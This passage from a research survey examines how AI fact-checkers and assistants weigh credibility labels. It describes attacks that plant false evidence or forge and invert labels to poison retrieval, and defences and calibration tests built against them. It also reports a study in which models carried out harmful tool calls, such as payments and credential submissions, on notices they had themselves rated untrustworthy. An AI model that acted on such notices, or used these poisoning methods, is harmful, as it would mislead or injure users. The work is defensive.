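Of the text tested in these experiments, the bare assertions come closest to an inverted label. They reversed fewer than one verdict in five, and planting eight times as many barely raised that share. But they carried no issuer's name. The same words might reverse more verdicts if they appeared to come from a reputable fact-checker, which neither study tested. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that real systems also use a passage's source, publisher and date as signs of credibility, which their experiments left out.

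Planted evidence and inverted labels call for different defences. Planted evidence consists of false facts, such as an invented study or regulation, which a model can compare with other records. A label alone gives only a conclusion, and its influence depends on the issuer's reputation. A state-aligned fact-checker's article can combine the two by supporting an inverted label with misleading evidence.

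Neither study separately reports how often the attacks made systems refute true claims, the result closest to silencing accurate news. In He and colleagues' test, most reversals probably made systems support false claims, because fact-checkers mainly examine false claims. Both studies also used models that are now old, and placed the false text directly in the collection, so neither tested whether an attacker could get it into search results.

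### Obeying or ignoring warnings

A model that always obeys warnings is easy to silence, and one that always ignores them is easy to mislead. Suppose a model meets 100 claims labelled "false", of which 80 are false and 20 are true. One issuer, with a good record, labelled 78 of the false claims and two of the true ones. A state-aligned issuer labelled the other two false claims and 18 true ones. (These numbers are invented.)

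| Policy | True claims dismissed | False claims repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Obey every label | 20 | 0 |
| Ignore every label | 0 | 80 |
| Obey half the labels at random | 10 | 40 |
| Obey only the issuer with the good record | 2 | 2 |

Making the model defer more or less to all labels reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the model has to distinguish between issuers. With enough evidence about the state-aligned issuer, it could even treat that issuer's "false" label as a sign that a claim is true, because the issuer is more likely to apply the label to a true claim than to a false one.

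Experiments have shown both errors. Schlichtkrull's models relayed most of the misleading documents when they saw no warning. In the SearchGEO study, Claude resisted the planted pages but also rejected a real product.

Stopping a model from stating a claim may take less effort than misleading it, because the attacker only has to create doubt. With the larger amount of planted text, bare assertions reversed 18.2% of DEFAME's verdicts and changed another 20.1% to "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the models' answers vary and the main results include no repeat run without planted text. An inconclusive verdict on a true claim might be enough to keep that claim out of an answer.

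An omission is also harder to notice. A user can check a claim that the council has banned barbecues, but if the assistant drops the report of the vote, the user doesn't know there is anything to check. Platform operators face a similar problem when hostile raters keep an accurate Community Note hidden.

The trade-off is reversed for reassuring labels. A model that trusts every "verified" tag is easier to mislead, and one that ignores them all may reject accurate but surprising news. Developers therefore can't solve the problem by telling a model to trust all labels equally.

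### Reading the reasons

An assistant can often detect an inverted label by reading the article behind it. It should identify the evidence, check it against other sources, and then ask whether the conclusion follows, which is the important step in the Iranian case.

A fact-check's verdict can be unreliable even when its details are accurate. According to Media Bias/Fact Check's *Global Fact Checking Network*, the GFCN's articles often cite official statistics within a partisan narrative. A model that checked each number but ignored what the article left out could accept the article's verdict.

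An honest issuer can also rely on a bad source. The Digital Forensic Research Lab and CheckFirst found links to the Pravda network in Community Notes (*Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, DFRLab, 2025). A note may link to such a site to criticise it, but if the site is the note's only evidence, approval from raters with different politics doesn't make that evidence any better.

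He et al. found that attackers succeeded more often when they could read an automated fact-checker's explanations and target the most important points. On InFact, using the explanations to decide where to concentrate a small amount of false evidence raised the success rate by 12.4 percentage points. Hiding the explanations would still be a poor defence, because users and other fact-checkers need them to find mistakes.

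### Finding a second issuer

A second verdict helps if it comes from an organisation with different backers and evidence. War on Fakes and the GFCN both have Russian state support, so their agreement on a claim about the war should count for little more than one verdict.

For claims about Iran, an assistant could compare a regime-linked verdict with one from Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checker. *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), by ASL19, the organisation behind Factnameh, examined a year of Grok replies that mentioned the fact-checker. When users asked about wartime images, Grok sometimes answered accurately and cited Factnameh and other professional fact-checkers, but at other times it failed to recognise manipulated images.

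Judging a claim by counting the sources for and against it can make an assistant easier to mislead. When Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge each retrieved passage separately and take a majority vote, the success rate of an attack using planted passages rose by an average of 21 percentage points. They suggest that a genuine passage often contains only part of the evidence, so it produces no verdict on its own, while each planted passage seems to settle the question. An assistant should therefore read the evidence behind competing verdicts together.

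Asmolov would prefer AI systems to present competing interpretations instead of ruling on what is true, partly because governments would find that harder to exploit. Asmolov adds that this doesn't make all claims equally valid. Chatbots can easily miss that distinction. In Alyukov and colleagues' audit, about a third of the answers citing Pravda sites presented them as part of a range of "conflicting reports", which helps a site that has invented its side of the conflict. If two issuers disagree about the barbecue vote, the assistant should look for the council's minutes before it presents the matter as a dispute.

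### Keeping a record of each issuer

When there is no second verdict, the issuer's past work may be the best guide, but a single accuracy score can hide repeated errors on one subject. Suppose a state-aligned site correctly debunks 90 viral animal photographs and publishes ten false verdicts about a war. Its overall accuracy is 90%, even though every verdict about the war was wrong. A useful record would show accuracy by subject and whether the mistakes consistently favour one side.

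Someone other than the issuer has to keep that record. According to Media Bias/Fact Check, investigations by Reporters Without Borders, DW and others found that the GFCN repeatedly misrepresented data, left out context and edited articles without disclosing the changes. An assistant that judged the GFCN by its current pages could miss errors that its editors had quietly removed. Dated copies would preserve those errors and help distinguish the GFCN from a fact-checker that openly corrects its mistakes.

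A new issuer has no track record, and an issuer could publish accurate verdicts for months before using its reputation to spread a false one. In both cases, the assistant has to give more weight to the evidence in the article and less to the issuer's name.

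## Training and building systems that use credibility labels

Developers can use an issuer's record of accuracy to influence a model's answers during training, when they rank pages, when they assemble the prompt, or inside the model as it reads. Researchers have tried all four, but most assumed that the credibility score was correct and studied how best to use it. Their results are therefore better evidence of the value of an accurate score than of how a system handles a forged one.

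### Ranking pages by their source

The simplest method reorders the search results before the model sees them. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply each document's similarity to the query by a number for its type of source:

score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(s)

The values of λ, which were chosen by hand, include 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.40 for users' posts and 0.30 for AI-generated text. The system multiplies a document's similarity by λ, so a government page with a similarity of 0.70 scores 0.63, while a forum post with a similarity of 0.90 scores 0.36. It rescores the 15 most similar documents this way and keeps the five with the highest scores.

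In a test with 120 health documents and ten queries, the method raised the share of relevant documents in the top five results from 48% to 72%. It did much less to keep out the ten documents in which the researchers had planted false medical claims. Those documents took 16 of the 50 top-five places without the method and 14 with it, and they became more common for two of the queries.

That test was easy because every false document was correctly labelled as AI-generated or user-generated. An attacker who relabelled a user's post as a government page would raise its multiplier from 0.40 to 0.90. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon acknowledge that such an attacker could avoid the penalty entirely.

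### Ratings in the prompt

A developer can instead leave the ranking unchanged and give the model information about each source. Ge, Wu and colleagues, in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), compared the two approaches on their CONFACT dataset. They took 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had rated true or false, turned each into a yes-or-no question and searched Google for it. For 611 claims, GPT-4 judged that some pages supported the claim and others contradicted it. One question was whether the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over remarks by President Macron. Mehr News Agency repeated a report that he had, while the BBC reported his denial.

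The researchers then added Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings at different stages. They removed pages from low-rated sites, added a credibility score to each passage's relevance score, or put a description of the source next to each passage in the prompt. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the "yes" and "no" answers.

| How the system used the ratings | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 66.1 | 70.8 |
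| To remove low-rated sites | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| To change the ranking | 62.8 | 67.8 |
| As descriptions in the prompt | 68.0 | 73.1 |

Descriptions in the prompt worked best, but they added only about two points. The paper's text mentions a 10-point gain for Llama 3.1, but in its results table no method beats that model's direct answer by much more than three. Plain accuracy would be misleading here because the right answer was "no" for 486 of the 611 questions, so a system that always answered "no" would be right about 80% of the time.

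Changing the ranking made the answers worse. Ge and colleagues suggest that the most credible source often lacks the relevant evidence. For example, the council's website may be the most reliable source on barbecues but have nothing on its front page about a ban. They also suggest that a single number loses much of what a written description contains.

The experiment treated Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings as correct. For sites without a rating, the researchers also tried descriptions written by a language model, but these brought no clear improvement. Site ratings may be a weak guide to individual claims. In a small test on 20 of the claims, four researchers answered the questions themselves and were right 49% of the time without the ratings and 50% with them.

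### Reducing attention to doubtful passages

With access to a model's internals, a developer can make it attend less to some passages. A language model reads its prompt through components called attention heads. Each head gives every earlier word, or fragment of a word, a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CrAM*, reduce the weights of words from passages with low credibility scores. They first convert the scores to a scale from 0 to 1:

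converted score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

They then multiply each word's weight by its passage's converted score, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again.

CrAM makes this change only in the heads that contribute most to wrong answers. To find them, the researchers gave the model 100 questions, each with a false document among genuine ones. They adjusted one head at a time and measured how much the probability of the false answer fell.

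The table shows how often Llama 3 8B, a small model that is now old, gave the exact right answer to general-knowledge questions. When given four Wikipedia passages and no false document, it was right 33.1% of the time.

| Four Wikipedia passages and one false document | Perfect scores | Scores from GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores not used | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| Scores written in the prompt | 29.9% | 24.2% |
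| Low-scoring documents removed | not tested | 26.6% |
| CrAM | 36.9% | 30.7% |

The researchers assigned the perfect scores, giving every Wikipedia passage a 10 and every false document a 1. GPT-3.5 scored the documents from its own knowledge and would rate a genuine document above a false one about 80% of the time. Even these imperfect scores helped, and reducing a document's influence worked better than deleting it.

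With perfect credibility scores, CrAM did better than the model had done with no false documents. This was an artifact of the test, in which many of the false documents named the right answer in order to deny it. One said that the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics was "not Roentgen, but Einstein". When the researchers blanked out the right answers, CrAM's result dropped to 33.8%.

The conversion formula always gives the lowest-scoring document a 0, however good it is. If four accurate pages score 10 and a fifth scores 9, the adjusted heads give the fifth no weight. A forged low rating on the council's own announcement would have the same effect.

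### Fine-tuning on credibility levels

Older models made poor use of credibility labels in the prompt, so some researchers trained them to do better. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called credibility-aware generation. The researchers took existing sets of questions and documents and marked each document or sentence as high, medium or low credibility. They gave GPT-3.5 the question, the marked documents and the correct answer, and had it write an explanation that referred to the credibility levels. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models to produce these explanations. The paper reports about 15,000 training examples, but the figures in its appendix add up to 27,440.

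The "credibility" labels in the training data measured relevance. A search program had scored how well each text matched the question, and the researchers divided those scores into three levels. They used source reliability only in testing. One test had 480 multiple-choice questions about the news, with fake articles written by language models and real ones from reputable sites. Every fake article was labeled "low" and every real one "high".

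When three-quarters of the articles were fake, Llama 2 7B answered 21% of the questions correctly with the levels in its prompt, which is worse than guessing among four options. After fine-tuning with levels and explanations, it reached 44%, and a fine-tuned Mistral model reached 61%. But a Llama 2 7B trained on the same questions without levels or explanations scored about 40%, so most of Llama's improvement on this test probably came from the extra training itself. The evidence that the levels help is stronger on questions about recent events with outdated pages mixed in, where Llama scored 59% when trained without levels or explanations and 83% when trained with them.

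When Pan and colleagues replaced the search program's credibility levels with perfect ones, the 7B model's accuracy rose by an average of 14.4 percentage points across three sets of questions. On the hardest set, it rose from 34% to 63%. A model trained to rely on labels would presumably lose a lot of accuracy if they were false, though the researchers did not test this.

### Estimating credibility from agreement

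*CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) doesn't use labels. It estimates each document's credibility from its similarity to the others, on the assumption that credible documents resemble one another.

A program first turns each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The method then imagines an ideal, true document that nobody has seen. If the documents stray from it independently, the squared distance between any two of them equals the sum of their own squared distances from the ideal one. With three documents, that is enough to work out how far document *i* is from the truth:

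eᵢ = (δᵢⱼ + δᵢₖ − δⱼₖ) / 2

Here δ is the squared distance between two documents, eᵢ is the error of document i, and the credibility score is 1/eᵢ. As an invented example, suppose documents A and B are at a squared distance of 2 from each other, and C is at a squared distance of 6 from both. A and B each have an error of (2 + 6 − 6) / 2 = 1, and C has an error of (6 + 6 − 2) / 2 = 5. A and B therefore get a score of 1, and C gets 0.2.

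CrEst puts the scores in the prompt or uses them to adjust attention, similar to CrAM. Putting the scores in the prompt raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 60% to 64% on one set of general-knowledge questions, but lowered Gemma 7B's accuracy from 27% to 23% on another set. The largest claimed gain, about 27 percentage points, seems to come from combining CrEst with a separate method in which the model explains how each document relates to the question.

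Forged labels don't affect CrEst because it doesn't use labels, but planted pages can defeat it. If A and B are copies of a hoax about the barbecue ban and C is the council's denial, the hoax scores five times as high as the denial. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that CrEst fails when more than half of the retrieved documents are unreliable. They consider this rare, citing a 2016 analysis of search results, but that analysis is weak evidence about a new rumour that somebody is actively promoting.

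### When the label is wrong

A false label or score has the same effect as a true one in all the methods that use them. A reranker promotes a forged government page that is rated credible, CrAM suppresses an accurate announcement that is rated unreliable, and a model fine-tuned on credibility levels discounts whatever is marked "low".

*Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (Su, Yang and Zhang, 2026) comes closest to training a model against wrong labels. Its test, TrustSwap, gives a model a claim and several pieces of evidence, each labeled with its source's reliability. The labels came mostly from Media Bias/Fact Check and from rules about domains. TrustSwap then swaps the "high" and "low" labels without changing the evidence. The model gives a verdict, its confidence, and whether it needs to search further.

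Su and colleagues want credibility labels to affect a model's confidence and its need to search further, but never its verdict. The labels affected confidence and the need for more searching as intended in 49 of 50 comparisons. But swapping the labels also changed between 4% and 23% of the confident verdicts given by Qwen3 models. Most of these changes were to or from "not enough information", but some reversed the verdict.

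Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, made the larger model (8 billion parameters) worse. Its share of changed verdicts in the main test rose from 10.5% to 15.0%, although the labels were not part of the reward. The model could use the labels as a shortcut during training, because every training claim with a low-rated source in its evidence happened to be false.

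To address this, the researchers showed the model each training claim twice, once with the original labels and once with the labels swapped, and rewarded the same verdict both times. This reduced the changes by 7% to 35% in four of six settings for the 4-billion-parameter model, but had no detectable effect for the larger model.

The test's standard is also debatable. In one example, a model had to check the claim that people had not practised social distancing at the funeral of the civil rights leader John Lewis. The model accepted the claim when a Facebook post about the church's precautions was labelled "low", but correctly rejected it when the label was changed to "high". The test counts this as a failure, even though ratings are meant to give better-rated sources more weight. When two sources contradict each other and nothing else separates them, a reliable label should be able to decide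 the verdict.

Su and colleagues checked only whether confidence moved in the right direction. The small model's confidence fell by an average of 7.3 percentage points when reliable sources became unreliable. Whether that was too little or too much depends on how accurate the labels were.

### Training against repetition

Schuster and colleagues' method deals with a narrower fault, the tendency of models to favour a fact that appears twice. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to answer as if each fact had appeared only once. They kept a frozen copy of the original model as a "teacher" and trained a "student" copy to match it. The training minimised this loss:

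loss = 0.2 × D(teacher on single facts, student on single facts) + 0.8 × D(teacher on single facts, student on repeated facts)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. The first part keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's, and the second penalises the student when repetition changes its answer.

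Suppose a government agency and a social media user make conflicting claims, and the teacher gives the agency's claim a 70% probability and the user's 30%. The student's prompt contains the user's claim twice, and the student gives the agency's claim only 30%. The divergence is then 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.3) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.7), or about 0.34. If the student gives the agency's claim 65% instead, the divergence is less than 0.01.

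The researchers trained the model on 1,500 examples with newspapers and named individuals as sources, then tested it on two new types of source, government agencies and social media users. They also told the trained model to assess the credibility of the sources, so the results below reflect both the training and the instruction.

| Percentage points | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of repetition, government against no source | 45.9 | 9.55 |
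| Preference for government over no source | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Effect of repetition, government against social media | 33.2 | 7.2 |
| Preference for government over social media | 3.4 | 9.1 |

In the comparison with no source, repetition bias fell by 79.2%, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference. Training took less than an hour on one graphics processor. Schuster and colleagues don't know whether the method works on realistic pages or other tasks.

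The same approach might stop the student from counting ten copies of one verdict as ten verdicts. But it also trains the student to imitate the teacher's preferences, whether or not they are sensible. If the teacher relied on every badge, the student would too, although it would count each badge only once.

### Rewarding the right probability

Teaching a model calibrated deference requires training it toward the probability that the evidence justifies. That probability is usually unknown for real labels, but a developer can construct cases where it is known. The scheme below combines existing techniques, and no published study appears to have tested it as a whole.

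1. Choose how often claims are false, how often an invented issuer makes mistakes, and how often an attacker controls its labels.
2. Use those rates to decide at random whether an invented claim is true and what label it gets.
3. Write the pages the model will read, with the claim, the label and some clues about the issuer, such as its record and whether its own site has the verdict.
4. Ask the model for the probability that the claim is false, and penalise the squared difference between its answer and the truth, which counts as 1 if the claim is false and 0 if it is true.

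If the correct probability is *p* and the model answers *q*, its average penalty is:

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The model can't change the first term on the right. The second term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by giving the correct probability. Statisticians call a scoring method with this property a proper scoring rule, and this one is the Brier score.

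In the earlier Bayesian example with 20% forgery, a claim labelled "false" had a 62% chance of being false. The penalties for different answers are:

| Model's answer | What the answer would reflect | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Ignoring the label | 0.338 |
| 0.62 | Allowing for errors and forgery | 0.236 |
| 0.89 | Assuming the label is genuine | 0.309 |
| 0.95 | Near-certainty | 0.345 |

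The scheme penalizes a model almost as much for ignoring the label as for being nearly certain. This is its main advantage, because training that penalized only misplaced trust would push a model to reject too much.

Rewarding a model only for correct verdicts would not teach it to report how confident it is. If it earned one point for each correct verdict, its best strategy would be to say "false" whenever a claim was more than 50% likely to be false, and it would gain nothing by distinguishing a 62% chance from a 99% one. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes this as a general limitation of such rewards, which encourage models to guess when they are uncertain.

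Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested the scoring part of the scheme on ordinary questions. Their model gave an answer and its confidence, *q*, in that answer. It earned a point for being right, minus the squared error of its confidence:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

"Correct" is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer with a probability *p* of being right scores *p*² on average when the model states *p* as its confidence, so the model does best by choosing the most likely answer and stating its real probability. Deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0, even though the stated confidence is perfectly accurate.

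Researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions and removed none, some or all of the passages needed to answer them. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.37 after training with a simple right-or-wrong reward and 0.03 after training with the new reward. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%. This is good evidence that a model can learn to report how well the passages support an answer. The experiment did not include sources of varying honesty.

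Reinforcement learning may not be necessary. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that when the developer knows the answer to a synthetic case, training directly on the scoring rule leads to the same best solution with less random variation. In the scheme above, the developer could use 0.62 itself as the target instead of a single claim's outcome.

A model trained this way might still output a probability of 0.62 and then write that the claim "has been debunked". The developer would also need to train the wording, for instance by having a second model estimate what probability a reader would infer from the answer and scoring that estimate too.

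### Shortcuts the model could learn

Artificial cases tend to contain patterns that make the right answer too easy to guess. If 62% of labelled claims in the training data were false regardless of issuer, a model could score well by always giving 0.62 as the probability that a claim is false. The error and forgery rates must therefore vary widely between cases, and some issuers' labels must be uninformative or usually wrong.

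The model could also memorise names. If Town Fact Check is always unreliable in training, the model learns to distrust that name and perhaps any that sound like it. Giving the same name a good record in some training examples and a bad one in others would force the model to use the record.

Writing style is harder to control. A language model that writes thousands of pages with forged labels may make them slightly more sensational than the pages with genuine ones, and the trained model would then detect the style instead of weighing the label. One remedy is to reuse the same page with different records for the issuer, so that only the record can explain a change in the right probability. Such patterns can easily get in by accident. In the data used by Su and colleagues, every claim with a low-rated source was false, which they had not planned.

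Most training cases should leave out the issuer's error rate and offer only evidence an assistant can find, such as past corrections, a failed search for the verdict, or a second fact-checker's conclusion. If every training page included an error rate, such as 5%, the model would learn to calculate with numbers that real pages never supply.

A model may also learn to assume the average forgery rate in its training data. Suppose that rate is 20%, but attackers control only 2% of labels on the pages the assistant later retrieves. The right probability in the barbecue example would then be 85%, and a model that still answered 62% would give genuine labels too little weight. Signs of forgery on the page would reduce this problem, but the developer would also have to adjust the model as attackers changed their behaviour.

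### Issuers the model has not seen

The scheme is useful only if the model can apply what it learned to issuers outside the training data. The evidence so far is mildly encouraging. The method against repetition worked on types of source that the model had not seen in training, though the test pages closely resembled the training pages. Models that Pan and colleagues trained on relevance also made some use of labels about source reliability, but those labels were all correct.

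Calibration transferred only partly to new kinds of questions. The model trained by Damani and colleagues had an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.03 on questions like those in its training and 0.21 on six other sets, which was still much better than the untrained model's 0.40. An error of 21 percentage points would be serious for labels, because it is roughly the difference in confidence between taking a verdict as genuine and allowing for 20% forgery.

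Training on invented issuers might not change how a model treats real ones such as Snopes and NewsGuard, because it has already been trained on a great deal of text about them. A developer could include real issuers in the new training data, but would then need their error rates on different subjects, which nobody has measured well. Until somebody does, a developer can train a model to use an issuer's record, but has to get the record from elsewhere.

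## Testing whether deference is calibrated

A model that weighs labels well changes its answer by as much as the evidence justifies, which accuracy alone can't measure. Most experiments on warnings and planted pages used only false claims, so a model could do well by distrusting everything. A better test would give a model the same page several times with different labels, and compare how much its answer changed with how much it should have changed given each label. No published study appears to have combined all the parts of such a test, but several have tried some of them.

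### Matched cases

Suppose a tester invents a town and writes a web page falsely reporting that its council has banned garden barbecues. The model answers the same question about each version of the page, each in a separate conversation.

| Added to the page | Example | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The article alone | | The model's starting estimate |
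| Neutral text | "Page layout updated in May" | Nothing | The effect of adding any text |
| Correct label | "False", and the fact-checker's own site has the verdict | Neutral text | The weight of a genuine verdict |
| Inverted label | "True", and the fact-checker's own site has the verdict | Neutral text | The damage from an issuer's mistake |
| Forged label | "False", but a search of the fact-checker's site finds nothing | Correct label | Whether the label's origin matters to the model |
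| Label about another claim | "False", about a rumoured hosepipe ban | Neutral text | Whether the model notices the label's scope |

The tester then repeats everything for a town that really banned barbecues, so the label "false" is wrong. Otherwise, a model could pass by distrusting every page.

The test includes neutral text because any added text can change a model's judgment. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that an unrelated message lowered one model's credibility ratings of genuine information by 0.30 points on a seven-point scale.

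Even a perfectly calibrated model will sometimes fail on inverted labels. If an issuer is nearly always right and the page contains no other evidence, following the issuer's rare mistake is reasonable. Some versions should therefore include evidence that exposes the mistake, such as the council's minutes.

Another useful pair tests whether the model can tell a confirmed origin from a claimed one. One version puts the words "verdict confirmed by the issuer" in a message from the program that fetched the page, and the other puts them in the page itself, where anyone could have typed them. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found a related weakness in nine models doing arithmetic. The models accepted a wrong answer more often when the user introduced it with "my calculator showed" than with "I believe", although nothing proved that the user had used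 a calculator.

### Issuers and recent claims

The same label should change a model's judgment of a claim more when it comes from a more accurate issuer. One way to test this is to invent issuers and give the model their track records. If an issuer puts "false" on 90% of false claims and 5% of true ones, its "false" label should multiply the odds that a claim is false by 18. The multiplier should be 3 if the rates are 90% and 30%, and 1 if both are 50%. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) similarly uses fictional informants with controlled accuracy records, so that a model's prior opinion of a real source can't affect the result.

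Tests with real sources instead measure whether the model already knows the sources' reputations. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) used 132 news sites, with reliability scores from Lin and colleagues' comparison of site ratings. They asked 13 models a question with a numerical answer, told each model that one of the sites had given a certain figure, and asked again. The figure ranged from one third of the right answer to three times the right answer.

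When two sites gave the same figure, the models shifted further toward it when it came from the more reliable site in only 51% or 52% of comparisons, and chance would produce 50%. Larger and newer models did no better on this measure, although the newest tested was GPT-5, which is now old. When the models rated each site first, their ratings correlated at 0.41 with the real scores, and their shifts correlated at 0.46 with those ratings. The models therefore misjudged some sites and only partly used their own judgments.

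However, the researchers paired sites and figures at random, so reliable sites were no more likely to be right, and trusting them more would not have improved a model's answers. Any test with equal numbers of right and wrong labels has the same problem, because a label that is wrong half the time should get no weight. Matched cases are good for measuring how much labels shift a model's answers, but to measure calibration, the tester has to weight the results by how often each kind of label would appear in practice.

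Some claims should also be too recent to appear in the model's training data, because the model may remember fact checks of older claims. *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2025) tested 15 models on questions that assumed a falsehood. The models reinforced falsehoods more when the falsehoods dated from after their training. The study did not use credibility labels, but it suggests that results on old claims are too optimistic. Claims about invented towns also avoid this problem, but recent real claims are more realistic, though they need regular replacement.

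### The ratio implied by a shift

The tester can turn a model's shift into a likelihood ratio by running the Bayesian calculation backwards:

implied ratio = odds after the label / odds before the label

Suppose a model gives the barbecue claim a 30% chance of being false, and 95% after it sees a genuine label with a ratio of 18. The odds have gone from 0.43 to 19, so the implied ratio is 44. A score for deference can compare the two ratios on a logarithmic scale:

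deference = ln(implied ratio) / ln(correct ratio)

A score of 1 is right, 0 means that the model ignored the label, and anything above 1 is over-deference.

| | Genuine label | Possibly forged label |
|---|---|---|
| Answer before the label | 30% | 30% |
| Correct ratio | 18 | 3.8 |
| Correct answer | 89% | 62% |
| Model's answer | 95% | 80% |
| Implied ratio | 44 | 9.3 |
| Deference | 1.3 | 1.7 |

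The model gives both labels a ratio about two and a half times too large. This makes its answer wrong by 18 percentage points for the possibly forged label and by 6 for the other. If the correct ratio is 1, the score is undefined, and the tester should report the implied ratio instead. The tester should also be careful with answers near 100%, because changing an answer from 99% to 99.9% raises the implied ratio about tenfold.

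A single starting point can give the wrong impression. Kawada and Kellis describe how models respond to a suggested answer with this formula, simplified here:

log-odds after = w × log-odds before + effect of the suggestion

A rational model would have a *w* of 1. In the nine arithmetic models, *w* was between 0.20 and 0.65, so each model partly discounted its own estimate when given a suggestion. If labels have the same effect, a model with a *w* of 0.4 and a label effect equal to a ratio of 27 would go from 30% to 95%, an implied ratio of 44, but from 70% to 97%, an implied ratio of 16. The model would seem to overweight the label on the first claim and slightly underweight it on the second. The test therefore needs claims with a range of starting estimates.

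The answer also doesn't show how easily new evidence would change it. In *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), models reached the same estimate by different routes and then saw the same 16 observations. In five of the six models in that comparison, the estimates moved apart, and one route produced shifts 1.6 to 2.5 times as large as the other. A label test could include a similar second step. After the model answers 62%, the tester shows it a statement from the fact-checker denying the verdict and checks that the label loses its influence.

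### Calibration error, benefit, harm and over-rejection

Calibration error is the gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. To calculate it, the tester groups answers with similar stated probabilities, finds the gap in each group between the average stated probability that a claim is false and the share of claims that were false, and averages these gaps.

The tester should measure calibration separately for each kind of label, because errors can cancel out when the kinds are pooled. Suppose half the labels are certainly genuine and warrant an answer of 89%, and the other half are possibly forged and warrant 62%. A model that answers 75% every time will have almost no calibration error overall, even though it can't tell the two kinds apart.

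The Brier score, the squared-error penalty from the training scheme, would detect this. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used it on 15 leading models and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The questions did not involve labels, but the result is a reason to measure calibration directly.

The same penalty can measure benefit and harm. The benefit of right labels is how much they reduce the total penalty compared with no label, and the harm of wrong labels is how much they increase it. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims with 20% forgery, 444 claims have a "false" label, of which 276 are false and 168 are true. A model that starts at 30% would get these results:

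| Model's answer to labelled claims | Benefit on false claims | Harm on true claims | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (ignores the label) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 62% (correct) | 95 | 49 | 46 |
| 80% | 124 | 92 | 32 |
| 95% | 135 | 137 | −2 |

A test that used only false claims would rank the 95% model first, even though that model would do better without the labels. Even the correct answer does some harm, so a tester who allowed no harm would be asking the model to ignore labels.

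Testers should measure over-rejection separately, because an average penalty doesn't show how often the model withholds something true. The over-rejection rate is the share of true claims the model calls false or leaves out, or the share of legitimate tasks it refuses. Testers should include unlabelled pages, since training against forged labels could make a model suspicious of everything.

The tester should also report results separately for claims the model judges correctly unaided. In Kawada and Kellis's experiments, a wrong answer close to the right one raised accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6% on problems the model almost never solved, but cut it from 100% to 41% on problems it otherwise always solved. Models were also more easily misled by mistakes they already tended to make. Gemma 4 31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time and comparable wrong answers 6% of the time.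 The tester should therefore make some inverted labels agree with errors the model makes unprompted.

### Acting on notices the model distrusts

The October 2026 study by Kanaan and colleagues is the best evidence that a model's stated trust poorly predicts what it will do. The study had models rate the messages, rather than giving them credibility labels, and tested whether they acted on their own ratings.

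The researchers had language models write 196 false notices from mostly fictional organisations, each paired with a legitimate notice. Of the false notices, 79 involved passwords, personal details or payments, and 117 involved logistics, such as a changed deadline or location. Five models read each notice and rated its credibility from 1 to 7. In the same conversation, a user then asked the model to do what the notice required. The model had simulated tools for submitting forms, paying, sending messages and adding calendar events. An action counted as harmful if the model made a complete tool call containing the damaging details.

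| Model | Harmful, no rating step | Harmful, rating first | Harmful, when rated 3 or lower | Harmful, with a warning | Legitimate, no warning | Legitimate, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 75% | 63% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91% | 83% | 73% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 97% | 72% | 67% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
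| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 48% | 29% | 27% | 7% | 89% | 48% |

Models acted on between 27% and 99% of the notices they had rated untrustworthy. Removing the request for a rating raised harmful actions by an average of 15 percentage points, with a rise of 27 points for notices about credentials and payments and 7 points for those about logistics. A test that always asks about trust first will therefore make a model look safer than it is in ordinary use.

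Some of the gap between rating and action arose because the models were obeying the user, who had explicitly asked for the action. When the user only forwarded the details and asked the model to handle them as it saw fit, harmful actions fell to 54% of their previous level. Among distrusted notices, they fell from 67% to 27%. Legitimate actions dropped by a similar proportion, so the models were acting less often overall, not getting better at telling the notices apart.

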